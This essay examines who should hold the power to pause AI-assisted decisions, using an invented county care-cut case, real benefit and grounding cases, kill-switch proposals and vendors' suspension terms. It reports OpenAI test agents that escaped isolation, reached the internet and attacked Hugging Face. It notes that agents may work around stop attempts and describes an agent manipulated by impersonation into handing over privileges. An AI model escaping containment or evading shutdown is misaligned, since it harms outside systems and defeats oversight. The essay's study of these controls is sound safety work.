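# Who may pause AI-assisted decisions, and the risk of one vendor or institution controlling that power

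## What a right to pause consists of and who can hold it

Public agencies, hospitals, banks and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to recommend decisions about people, and sometimes to make or carry them out. These decisions can cut a benefit, refuse a loan or select a target. Some are wrong, and somebody has to halt them before they do harm. The right to pause is the recognised authority to temporarily halt an AI-assisted decision or the system behind it. A person or body that can exercise this right is a holder. Holders have power over everyone who depends on the decision, including people who need it to go ahead.

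In an invented example, a county agency pays for care workers to visit 3,000 disabled residents at home. A nurse assesses each resident once a year. The agency's case-management program runs on rented cloud servers. It sends each assessment to a language model on another company's servers, and the model recommends a number of weekly care hours. A caseworker approves or changes the number. The program then sends the resident a letter, and the new hours begin thirty days later. This year the model has recommended cuts for 400 residents, including a woman whose care would fall from 40 hours a week to 26. The company that supplies the model is the vendor. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions. The woman is an affected person, someone whose treatment, money, liberty or opportunities the decision changes.

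The size of her cut comes from a real case. Nebraska's health department reduced funding for Nicholas Bessey, a man with developmental disabilities, by 35 percent after assessing him with a new algorithmic system called interRAI, although his condition had not improved, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*. The organisation is helping to bring the suit, so this is one side's account. Arkansas had made a similar change a decade earlier, replacing nurses' discretion with an algorithm in January 2016. That autumn a federal judge ruled for the residents because the state had not given adequate notice, a ruling that protected more than 7,000 people, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016).

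### A pause and its neighbours

A veto blocks a decision permanently, while a pause only delays it. If the elected county board can strike out the 400 cuts, it decides how much care people get. If it can only delay the cuts for sixty days, the agency still makes that decision afterward. A pause can amount to a veto when nobody can make its holder end it. A vendor that may suspend a customer's account for as long as it likes has an operational veto, the power to prevent a customer's lawful use of the vendor's system.

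A permanent shutdown leaves nothing to resume. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the law on halting machines and software, gives the example of the photo-app company Everalbum. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent.

An appeal asks someone to review a decision, but may not pause it in the meantime. In a later Arkansas lawsuit, legal aid lawyers contended that the state was still cutting care for people who had appealed against their reductions, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*. The plaintiff, a 71-year-old with leukaemia, had gone from 33 hours of care a week to 24. An appeal that leaves a cut in place is like the passenger alarm on a British train between stations. Perez explains that the alarm applies the brakes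 if pulled at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides where to stop.

Pausing AI development is different from pausing AI-assisted decisions. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists tools for pausing development, including limits on the computing power used in training and capability levels that trigger a halt. Half of US adults say development should pause, according to *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026). A halt to development would not affect the county's model, which the vendor has already trained and deployed.

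### The parts of the right

Any right to pause has a holder, a trigger, a scope, a duration, a default state, a release and some form of review. Changing one of these can shift power from one party to another, even if the rest stay the same.

The most visible choice is who holds the right to pause. Perez notes that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. If the county copied that rule, every caseworker could recommend a pause, but the director could ignore every recommendation.

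The trigger is the finding or event that permits a pause. Under the European Union's AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system must suspend it when the deployer has "reason to consider" that it presents a risk. This is a low bar, but the deployer judges whether it has been met. Under Vietnam's AI law, the trigger is a serious incident. In the county, any resident who has seen her file could invoke a trigger such as "the file contains a factual error", but she could not invoke one such as "the model's cuts are wrong more often than the nurses' were", because only the agency has the records to show it.

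The scope of a pause can be one decision, one user, one capability or a whole model. A narrow pause requires a way to apply it only to its target. In June 2026, a US order aimed at foreign users cut off everyone's access to two Anthropic models because the company could not sort its users by nationality. The duration of a pause determines who has to act next. If it has no end date, whoever wants the decision to go ahead must get the pause lifted, but if it expires automatically, whoever wants it to continue must renew it. The US environmental regulator's power is time-limited in this way, since in some emergencies it may halt pollution by its own order for up to sixty days.

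The default state, meaning what happens while the pause lasts, gets too little attention. Two pauses with the same holder, trigger and scope can leave the woman with different hours. If the county halts its program before her thirty days run out and leaves the old decision in place, she keeps her 40 hours. If it halts the program a week after the cut has begun and freezes everything as it is, she stays on 26 hours until somebody lifts the pause.

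Nebraska faced this problem in August 2026. *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool* (Dunker, 2026) reported that the state had commissioned a review of interRAI. A review does not halt anything by itself, and *Advocates of Nebraska's 'most vulnerable' call on Pillen to pause funding cuts* (Gonzalez, 2026) described disabled people, parents and state lawmakers asking the governor to suspend the cuts until the review was over. The Disability Alliance of Nebraska made a separate demand about what people with reduced funding should receive in the meantime, according to *Families say Nebraska's new tool to assess disabilities doesn't match loved ones' lives* (Reyes, 2026).

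A stopped system can also be dangerous. Perez recounts that in July 2013 firefighters in Quebec shut down the burning locomotive of a parked oil train, which left nothing running to supply its air brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and forty-seven people died. Designers can also make stopping the default. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall interviews Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who suggests building chips that run only while a message from the authorities arrives every minute. Whoever sends the message could then halt the system by ceasing to send it.

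Release is the act or rule that ends a pause. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 without setting a date for its return. Airlines had to complete specified corrections, which regulators could check, on each aircraft before it flew again. In 2018, an Arkansas state judge barred the human services department from using its home-care algorithm until the department announced rules for the algorithm, and state law allowed the department to adopt some rules on an emergency basis, according to the Associated Press (2018). Release in that case depended on a procedure carried out by the same department that wanted to use the algorithm again.

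Reviewers judge afterwards whether the holder was right. A holder can err by pausing a decision that should have gone ahead (a false halt) or by failing to pause one that should not have (a missed halt). Review may be weaker than it looks. After a US court blocked the government's six-month halt to deepwater drilling following the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, the government withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt. Reviewing only false halts is also dangerous, because a holder who answers only for those has a strong reason not to pause. Incentives already discourage pausing. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that they "are just not aligned to use a kill switch", because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs.

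### Ability, authority and knowledge

Stopping a decision takes the technical ability to do it, the legal authority to order it and the knowledge that it needs stopping. Perez argues that with AI systems, different parties often have these. In the county's case, the vendor could cut the agency off within minutes, but it sees only the text passing through its model and cannot tell who will manage on 26 hours. The woman finds out in the first week, but she has no access to the program and cannot give the agency orders. The state health department, which funds the care, has the authority to tell the county to stop, but it has no access to the program either and hears of trouble months late.

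A party able to pause a decision may also say that the decision belongs to someone else. A private insurer that manages public health benefits in Iowa intends to cut one disabled man's home care by about $3,200 a month. Its leaders told a judge that they were following state officials' direction, according to KFF Health News' *Trump's Cuts to Medicaid Threaten Services That Help Disabled People*.

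Even the technical ability to interrupt an AI system has several owners. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a November piece for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes "intervention levels" that run from chips and data centres to networks, accounts and the software through which a system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who control the switch there and can execute an order to use it. The owner need not be the company that developed the technology. Every level also offers both surgical and blunt actions. On a network, an owner could block one internet address or cut the connections among many; in a data centre, an owner could disconnect a single chip or the entire site. Blunter actions do more collateral damage, so Feldgoise and colleagues want anyone issuing an order to look for the least disruptive mechanism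 that will work, find out who owns it and how to reach them, and settle how to verify the result.

They would also have the person giving the order ask what caused the incident. This matters a good deal in the county, because the cuts may come from a ceiling on night-time care that the agency wrote into its own instructions to the model. If so, the vendor could withdraw the model and the agency could rent another, but the same cuts would return.

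Stopping a system at one level leaves work running at the others. Perez distinguishes six levels in a system that acts through software: the model, its connections to other tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them and the power supply. If the county's vendor stops the model, no new recommendations appear, but the program still sends the letters in its queue, and the cuts that have begun continue.

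Perez also tried to measure which element tends to be missing. Two language models from rival companies classified reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, and he settled their disagreements under rules fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents he kept, 972 involved no stop. In 632 of those, a stop was possible but absent; 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. For economic harms, the category nearest to a benefit cut, missing authority accounted for 92 percent.

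These figures are less reliable than they look. Such a catalogue seldom includes quiet, successful halts. The two models at first agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent of cases, and a coding rule counted deepfakes and similar content as gaps in authority. Among systems that assist a human decision, like the county's, the share falls to 58 percent, based on 59 incidents. Still, it would be surprising if nobody could switch off a tool that produces recommendations on a server, and the doubt is about who has the authority to do so.

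### The possible holders

A vendor can refuse requests, suspend a customer or withdraw the model, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay in 2016 within a day of Tay's first racist posts. The cloud host can shut down the servers it rents out or cut their connection. A deployer can disconnect the system or tell staff to work without it. The front-line operator, who receives the AI system's output, can decline to act on it. Regulators can suspend a permit or order a product off the market. California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021. Courts can forbid a use, and in 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. An affected person can complain, appeal or sue, but that alone halts a decision only where a rule requires it.

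Of the 241 incidents where Perez found a stop, 76 were stopped by private organisations' own decisions, 58 by agencies' orders, 41 by courts, 34 by infrastructure providers and 32 by automatic cut-offs inside the system.

In the invented county, the following parties could stop the woman's cut, all 400 cuts, or both.

| Party | The woman's cut | All 400 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | Appeals; the cut waits only if the rules say so | Cannot, unless she wins a court order that covers everyone |
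| Caseworker | Rejects the recommendation or holds the file | Cannot; may report a pattern to the director |
| Agency director | Restores her hours | Disconnects the model and returns the work to nurses |
| County board | Has no practical route to a single file | Votes to suspend the scheme |
| Firm that maintains the program | Removes her letter from the queue, if the agency asks | Revokes the program's access to the model or stops all letters |
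| Vendor | Could block one request, but does not know whose it is | Suspends the agency's account or withdraws the model; cuts already approved continue |
| Cloud host | Cannot single her out | Shuts down the servers, along with every other service on them |
| Data-centre operator or electricity utility | Cannot single her out | Cuts the power, for the county and for strangers |
| State health department | Directs the county to restore her hours | Orders the county to stop using the tool |
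| National regulator | Has no practical route to a single file | Orders the vendor to withdraw the model, for all its customers |
| Court | Orders the agency to keep her at 40 hours | Forbids the agency to use the tool until it meets a condition |

The director comes closest to having everything needed to stop the model. She can disconnect it and has the authority to do so, but she learns of mistakes only when caseworkers and residents tell her. She is also responsible for the budget, and the cuts ease the pressure on it.

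## Arguments for dividing the right and for giving it to one holder

Since the director's budget gives her a reason not to pause, the county could give other people the right to pause as well, or it could keep her as the only holder and hold her accountable for how she uses it. Dividing the right can mean that each of several holders may pause a decision alone, or that several must agree to pause it. These arrangements have nearly opposite effects, so an argument for one often doesn't support the other.

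### Conflicts of interest

The most familiar argument for division runs as follows:

1. A holder who profits when decisions go ahead will pause too seldom, and a holder who profits from a stoppage will pause too often.
2. The parties closest to the switch nearly always profit in one of these ways.
3. A second holder with different interests can correct the bias.
4. So no party close to the switch should hold the right alone.

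There is good evidence for the first two premises. Perez points out that an AI developer usually knows the most about its model's dangers and also has a financial and reputational stake in its continued use. Under a voluntary European code of practice, developers promise to restrict or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but each developer decides for itself whether they are. A company's interests also affect how it carries out someone else's order. A US court required Apple to let app makers link to outside ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them and made users pass through a warning screen. The court held Apple in contempt, and the case is now before the Supreme Court.

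A party can also profit from stopping an AI system. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, describes a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system and may need days to persuade that company to shut it down. Giving the developer its own switch would remove the delay but would also let it turn off a competitor.

The third premise is the weak one. In the county, the director, the elected board and the state health department all save money when care hours fall, so giving the board and the department the right to pause as well would do little for the woman facing the cut. A single judge, whose salary does not depend on the outcome, would probably protect her better than all three. The argument therefore supports giving the right to a holder with no stake in the outcome, which could be one person.

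### Knowledge far from the switch

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate with each other and got onto the open internet, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Perez's account, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face saw the harm but could only shut the agents out of its own systems, and OpenAI, which could have switched them off, did not know they were responsible.

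*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) argues for a legal duty to build kill switches, based partly on those four days. But a better switch at OpenAI would have stayed unused until somebody there knew to press it. The incident is stronger evidence for letting some people far from the switch start a pause. They often see harm first, but their warnings arrive late or get lost, and a pause has to come before the harm is done.

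In the nineteenth century, railways gave several kinds of worker the power to stop a train. Perez cites the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, which required drivers, guards and gatekeepers to carry small explosive charges while on duty. Any of them could clip a charge to the rail, and a driver who heard it go off had to stop.

People who know something is wrong and have a switch to stop it may still not use it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and the steps caught his shirt. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Even trained airline pilots abandon only about 3 percent of the unstable landing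 approaches they are required to abandon. Letting anyone use a stop control also invites misuse. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its alarms in 2018.

People close to a harm also see only part of it. The woman knows that 26 hours is too few for her, but she cannot tell whether the model was wrong about the other 399 residents. Somebody has to collect the reports and look for a pattern. Her knowledge justifies a power to pause her own cut and a right to an answer, but it gives her little basis for deciding when the whole system should resume. The right to an answer is important because people who see no response to an alarm can put themselves in danger. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody told them so, and they saw no response. About thirteen of them, including children,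 climbed out onto the track.

### A holder who fails

When a sole holder is asleep, mistaken, under pressure or locked out of her account, nobody else can pause a harmful decision. If a second holder can also pause it, and would fail only for different reasons, the decision gets through only when both fail at once. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the plane on the 11th and the European regulator on the 12th, so passengers there did not have to wait for the United States regulator, which had certified the plane and grounded it on the 13th.

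This works only if the holders fail for different reasons. Perez notes that organisations using AI cannot inspect the model, and regulators are only beginning to learn how to evaluate one, so both rely on what the vendor tells them. If the vendor is wrong, both will probably be wrong too. The protection also disappears if the holders must agree before a pause begins, because one absent holder can then prevent it, and the county has two points of failure instead of one.

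### Disagreement about values

Suppose the 400 cuts would pay for visits to disabled people on a waiting list. One resident thinks the county must first provide the care it has already promised, while another thinks the hours should go to whoever needs them most. Better data about the model would not settle their disagreement. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that people who reason carefully and in good faith will keep disagreeing about morality and religion, a condition he called reasonable pluralism.

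The argument for dividing the right is that whether a harm is serious enough to justify a pause depends partly on values. A sole holder would apply her own values to everybody, but she has no standing to settle such questions for people who reasonably reject those values. So people with different outlooks should share the right.

Sharing the right to pause is difficult because no voting rule is neutral between the two residents. If a holder from each outlook can pause alone, whoever objects most readily always wins. The 40 hours continue, people on the waiting list keep waiting, and the whole county has to follow the most cautious outlook. If all the holders must agree before anything stops, the advantage passes to those who want the cuts.

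Dividing the right by scope works better where decisions can be separated. A patient might refuse an AI-assisted reading of her own scan while the hospital keeps using the tool for everyone else, without the patients having to agree about AI. The 400 cuts all draw on one budget, so they are harder to separate. For them, it seems better to have an elected body debate values beforehand and write the result into the trigger. The holder would then mostly have to judge whether the facts meet the trigger.

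### Domination

The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to worry even about a holder who never misuses the power. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another when they can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to consider the other's interests and opinions. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave still has to stay in his favour. The slave is unfree by Pettit's definition, though he would be free if freedom meant only that nobody was interfering.

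One argument for dividing the right to pause is that unchecked power over someone's important choices makes that person less free, however kindly the holder uses it. A vendor that may suspend the county's account whenever it likes has this sort of power over the county, even if it never uses it. The agency might tone down a public complaint about the model's errors to keep the vendor friendly. A director who alone can pause the cut, and who owes nobody a reason, has the same sort of power over the woman. If the right were divided, other holders could check that power.

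Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older idea of freedom as non-interference, reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. On their view, a reliably kind holder takes away very little freedom. This reply is partly persuasive, but reliability is hard to judge in advance because a vendor can change its owners or policy after a customer has come to depend on it.

Thomas Simpson raised a different difficulty in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). People who could not dominate anyone alone could do so by acting together, so if the mere capacity to interfere counts as domination, some possible group always dominates everybody. This matters for dividing the right to pause, because three officials whom the woman cannot question have as much power over her as one such official would.

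Pettit includes the dispersal of power among the safeguards a constitution needs, but he also insists that the people affected must be able to contest what power-holders do. An example in his *On the People's Terms* (2012) shows why control by those affected matters. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard, to be returned only at a day's notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over at midnight, he interferes with the man's choice without dominating him, because the man set the terms. By this standard, one holder who works under rules that residents helped to write, and can challenge, dominates them less than a committee that answers to nobody. Pettit's theory therefore supports making holders answerable much more directly than it supports having many of them.

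### The case for one holder

Much of the case for giving the right to pause to a single holder repeats Alexander Hamilton's defense of a single president in *Federalist No. 70* (1788). He argued that one person acts with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", and warned that sharing the office would hide faults and destroy responsibility.

Speed is the most obvious argument for giving the right to one holder. The Conficker computer worm began to spread in November 2008, and containing it required antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers from many places to work together. Perez quotes a participant recalling that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A sole holder needs nobody's consent. But the delay comes from requiring consent, and a group can avoid it by letting any member start a pause alone. If five people each have that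 right, the pause begins as soon as the first of them acts.

Responsibility is also easier to assign to one holder. Under a Korean law, the head of any central government agency may require another agency, a provider or a user to carry out an emergency shutdown. Each agency head could reasonably expect another to act. Naming one holder would fix that, but it would not ensure that the holder gives reasons. The Commerce Department alone issued the US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, and it disclosed no specific national-security finding. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government has enormous power over the most advanced AI and no coherent standard for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

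Having one person in command matters most where stopping is itself dangerous. Operators must shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because closing one valve at the wrong moment can cause the release they are trying to prevent. US law leaves emergency shutdown to qualified operators for this reason. In the county, a cloud host that switched off the servers halfway through a mailing would leave some residents without letters, and the agency might not know which ones. One person should direct how a pause is carried out, though others can still have the right to call for it.

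When the evidence is a software weakness that criminals could use, the need for secrecy favours a small number of holders, because each additional holder who is told about it could leak it. But with fewer holders, fewer people can notice a mistake. Anthropic maintained that the weakness behind the June order was narrow and already known, and outsiders could not check this against the evidence that the government had kept to itself. A judge with a security clearance could have done so. Secrecy is a reason to choose the second reviewer carefully, and the need for it weakens once the flaw has been repaired.

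A group that shares the right also risks hold-up, in which one member withholds consent until the others give it something it wants. In seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Poland, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and void its work, and foreign powers paid deputies to do it. If every party in the county had to agree before the model resumed, the firm that maintains the program could ask for a higher fee in exchange for its consent. Hold-up is a serious objection to requiring unanimity, but a much weaker one to majority rule or to a pause that expires unless somebody renews it.

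More holders also give an attacker more targets. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger after he changed his display name to match the owner's. If ten people can pause the county's program, someone who wants to disrupt care can impersonate any of them. But an attacker who wants a harmful decision to go through has to keep all ten from pausing it. So the number of holders should depend partly on which attack is more likely and which would do more damage.

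The argument from democratic mandate has been the most prominent in 2026 because of a dispute over military AI. Anthropic supplied AI to the US military and objected to certain uses of it, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge set the designation aside in August, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label in a related case in September, with one judge dissenting, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

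The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Donald Trump's first administration, supported the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks the terms of war should be set by officials who answer to the president and the public, not by a company that seeks profit. He adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* goes further and argues that the government may treat a vendor's conditions as a supply-chain concern once its technology is part of national-security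 operations.

The argument about accountability is strong, since nobody elected Anthropic's managers and voters cannot remove them. It supports denying a vendor an operational veto over the armed forces, but it does not show that one official should decide alone. Legislators and judges also have public mandates, and military lawyers have one indirectly. Much also depends on the word "lawful", because someone other than the commander has to be able to say when an operation is unlawful.

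A democratic mandate also comes with conditions. *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Hwang and Roland, 2026) supported Anthropic, arguing that Congress gave the department substantial power over supply-chain risks but also prescribed the procedures and conditions for using it. Officials who skip those requirements cannot rely on the voters' authority, because the voters' representatives wrote them. The appeals court nevertheless sided with the Pentagon, so the argument is more useful for understanding what a democratic mandate requires than for explaining the outcome of the case.

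### The proposals in *The Law of Stop*

Perez offers the most detailed plan for combining many holders with one source of orders. He asks not only who is able and authorized to stop a system, but also what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator, since anyone can see the danger and press the button. Stopping a chemical plant requires trained operators, and stopping a train requires coordination with other trains. AI agents combine these difficulties, because they act through several companies' systems and may work around an attempt to stop them.

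He then examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contained a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those, from the European Union, Korea and Vietnam, applied to systems in operation. None specified who may authorise a return to service.

His remedy, which he calls plural interruptibility, separates the ability to stop a system from the authority to order a stop. Everyone who controls a level of the system, from the model down to the power supply, would have a legal duty to keep a working means of stopping it and to use it when ordered. The public agency that oversees the system would gain an emergency power over companies at lower levels, such as those that provide computing power or host models, but only to avert serious and imminent harm. In each order, the agency would have to identify the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users,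 give reasons, set the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that those conditions have been met. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Affected parties would get prompt review.

Before deployment, a joint plan would bind everyone whose cooperation is needed for a stop. The system would have to verify that a stop order was genuine, using a method the AI agent could not tamper with.

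Perez spreads the ability to stop systems widely but keeps the power to give emergency orders with one agency. He warns that a single authority would have to stay in contact with every level, put the steps in order and check that each had worked, and that this would be even harder for several agencies, with one supervising developers and another supervising computing providers. Expiry dates and review protect people against an agency that stops too much, but they do less about one that refuses to act, perhaps because the government itself wants the system running.

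His rules about knowledge would partly fill this gap by changing European law in three ways. Deployers could see the vendor's testing records for the systems they operate. They would report serious incidents to the regulator and the vendor at the same time, instead of telling the vendor first, as they must now. If a deployer presented credible evidence, the regulator would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Perez also wants outside evaluators to have enforceable rights to inspect models, dispute findings and get answers from the regulator, and he discusses public incident databases and whistleblower protection as further sources of evidence.

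The plan gives affected people less. Perez thinks that somebody contesting a loan or a grade wants the decision revisited and doesn't need to halt the model, a step he would reserve for systematic errors. But the woman in the county also needs the agency to suspend her own cut while it reconsiders, which is a much smaller step than halting the model.

The last part of the plan assumes that some stops will fail. Perez follows the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are a normal feature of systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Equipment that an AI agent controls would need a manual stop that anyone present could use without a password. Hospitals, banks and utilities would owe the public a minimum service during an interruption. A hospital, for example, would need enough staff and records to triage patients. The overseeing agency would need its own plan for working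 without the AI systems it might order stopped. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records, and individuals would be entitled to keep their medical and financial records somewhere the agent could not reach.

Perez would also require a delay before certain actions become irreversible. A bank, for example, might hold a transfer before settling it. This changes the argument about speed, because slower holders would have time to act. The county already has a delay of thirty days between the letter and the new hours. A panel of residents, nurses and officials could meet several times in that period, but it could not convene in the seconds an agent needs to sell a portfolio of shares.

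### Starting, continuing and ending a pause

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the right to pause as a single power. Starting, continuing and ending a pause are different powers, and the arguments for dividing a power or giving it to one holder apply differently to each.

Speed, dispersed knowledge and the risk of an absent holder are all reasons to let any one of several people start a pause alone, provided that it is short and narrow enough for a mistaken pause to do little damage. A longer pause does more harm, but it also allows more time to gather evidence and hear objections. Conflicts of interest, disagreements about values and the demand for a democratic mandate matter most at this stage, so it makes sense to ask more people to agree, or to require a decision from someone with no stake in it. Hold-up is mainly a risk when ending a pause, because the most stubborn holder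 controls the outcome if every holder must consent. But if the director can end any pause at once, the caseworker's power to start one has little effect.

The county could divide these powers among different people. The woman or her caseworker could pause the cut to her hours for fourteen days without anyone's permission. The pause would then lapse unless a hearing officer paid from outside the county's budget renewed it. It would end once a nurse had reassessed her and the hearing officer had confirmed the result. No single party could keep her at 40 hours indefinitely, and the director could not cut her to 26 during the review.

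Two American bills each address one of these powers but neglect another. California's PAUSE Act, which the state did not enact, would have silenced a companion chatbot after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours. The company would have had no discretion over the trigger, but a human moderator who was its own employee or agent would have decided what happened next. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to shut down a system after a defined incident. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Perez observes that the bill sets no time limit for the order and no conditions for resuming.

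Separating the powers does not prevent all harm, because some pauses do damage immediately or leave lasting damage. After the 2010 halt to deepwater drilling, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A holder can also prolong a short pause by starting a new one each time the old one expires, unless the rules forbid a second pause on the same grounds. The hardest cases are decisions that cannot wait at all. A commander whose targeting system stops for an hour during an attack may lose people in that hour, whoever has the power to end the pause. Thayer's objection to a vendor's veto is strongest in combat, where the power to start a pause may be the only one that matters.

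## How an AI vendor can stop its customers' systems

Whether a vendor could stop a commander's targeting system during an attack depends first on where the model runs. Most customers' programs send each request to the vendor's servers, or to a cloud company that runs the model for the vendor. The county's program works this way, so the vendor could refuse any request for a recommendation. Some customers, including armed forces, run their own copy of the model on a network the vendor cannot reach, so the vendor cannot block their requests.

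A vendor has five main means of stopping a customer's use of its model.

| Means | Speed on the vendor's servers | Warning to the customer | When the model runs on the customer's own network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the account | Minutes | Often none | The copy keeps running, but support and new versions stop |
| Withdrawing the model | Usually months; at once in an emergency | Usually a published retirement date | The copy keeps running |
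| Restricting a capability | Hours or days | Often none, until requests fail | Works only through a filter that the vendor can still update |
| Training a new version to refuse | Weeks or months | The customer can find out by testing | Works only after the customer installs the new version |
| Letting a licence lapse | On the date in the contract | Yes, from the day of signing | Ends the legal right to use the copy, which may go on working |

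### Suspending an account

A customer's program attaches an access key to every request. To suspend the account, the vendor marks the key as invalid, and the next request returns an error instead of an answer. In the county, the caseworker would open the next resident's file and find no recommended hours. Because the vendor cannot block only the bad decisions, the suspension would stop a mistaken cut but also hold up the file of someone who has just left hospital and needs care that night.

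Contracts usually let the vendor suspend an account on its own judgment. Amazon Web Services rents out other companies' models as well as servers. In 2025, its customer agreement allowed suspension "immediately upon notice to you" if Amazon determined that a customer's use posed a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 allowed suspension to prevent a "credible risk of harm or liability", but promised reasonable efforts to warn the customer and let it fix the problem first. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms allowed suspension if the company reasonably believed that the customer was breaking its usage policy.

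Clauses like these give the vendor nearly full control over a pause. It decides whether the trigger has been met, how much to switch off and when to restore the service. The customer can sue afterwards, but such contracts commonly cap damages at about a year's fees, so a vendor that suspends too readily risks little beyond losing the customer's business. The people who depended on the customer's decisions have no contract with the vendor.

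Three episodes involving Microsoft in 2025 show how different the reasons for a cut-off can be. They mostly concerned email and cloud storage, but vendors control access to AI models through the same kind of account.

In July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft holds a large stake. Within days, Microsoft cut off Nayara's staff from their email and the messaging program Teams, apparently because Microsoft also had to comply with European law. Nobody had accused Nayara of misusing its email. Nayara said it had received no warning and went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required the cut-off. Microsoft restored the service after about a week.

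Microsoft stopped providing some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, because of how the unit had used them. The Guardian and two partner publications reported in August 2025 that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, while its cybersecurity work for Israel continued. The halt was narrow, had a stated reason, and protected people who had no say in the contract, but it came very late. By the Guardian's account, the system had been running since 2022, and the unit moved its data within days of the newspaper's first article. Microsoft said its privacy commitments had kept it from seeing what the newspaper's sources described,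 and other vendors that respect their customers' privacy will often learn of misuse late for the same reason.

The remaining case is disputed. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court, but acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It is still unclear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected Khan, who had to move to a Swiss email provider.

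### Changing the model, or taking it away

A vendor that withdraws a model takes it away from every customer, including those whose use nobody has complained about. Vendors normally do this for commercial reasons, because a newer model has replaced the old one. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least sixty days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Withdrawals can be much faster. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days after they protested. Krikorian recounts in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that Anthropic withdrew two models just as abruptly to comply with the June 2026 order.

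A vendor can also leave the model running and restrict one capability. The vendor uses separate software to screen requests and answers and block those in a forbidden category. If the county's vendor decided that its model should not set care hours, it could block those requests and still let the agency use the model to summarise nurses' notes. This is the vendor's most precise option, but the customer may not be able to tell whether the model is restricted or faulty.

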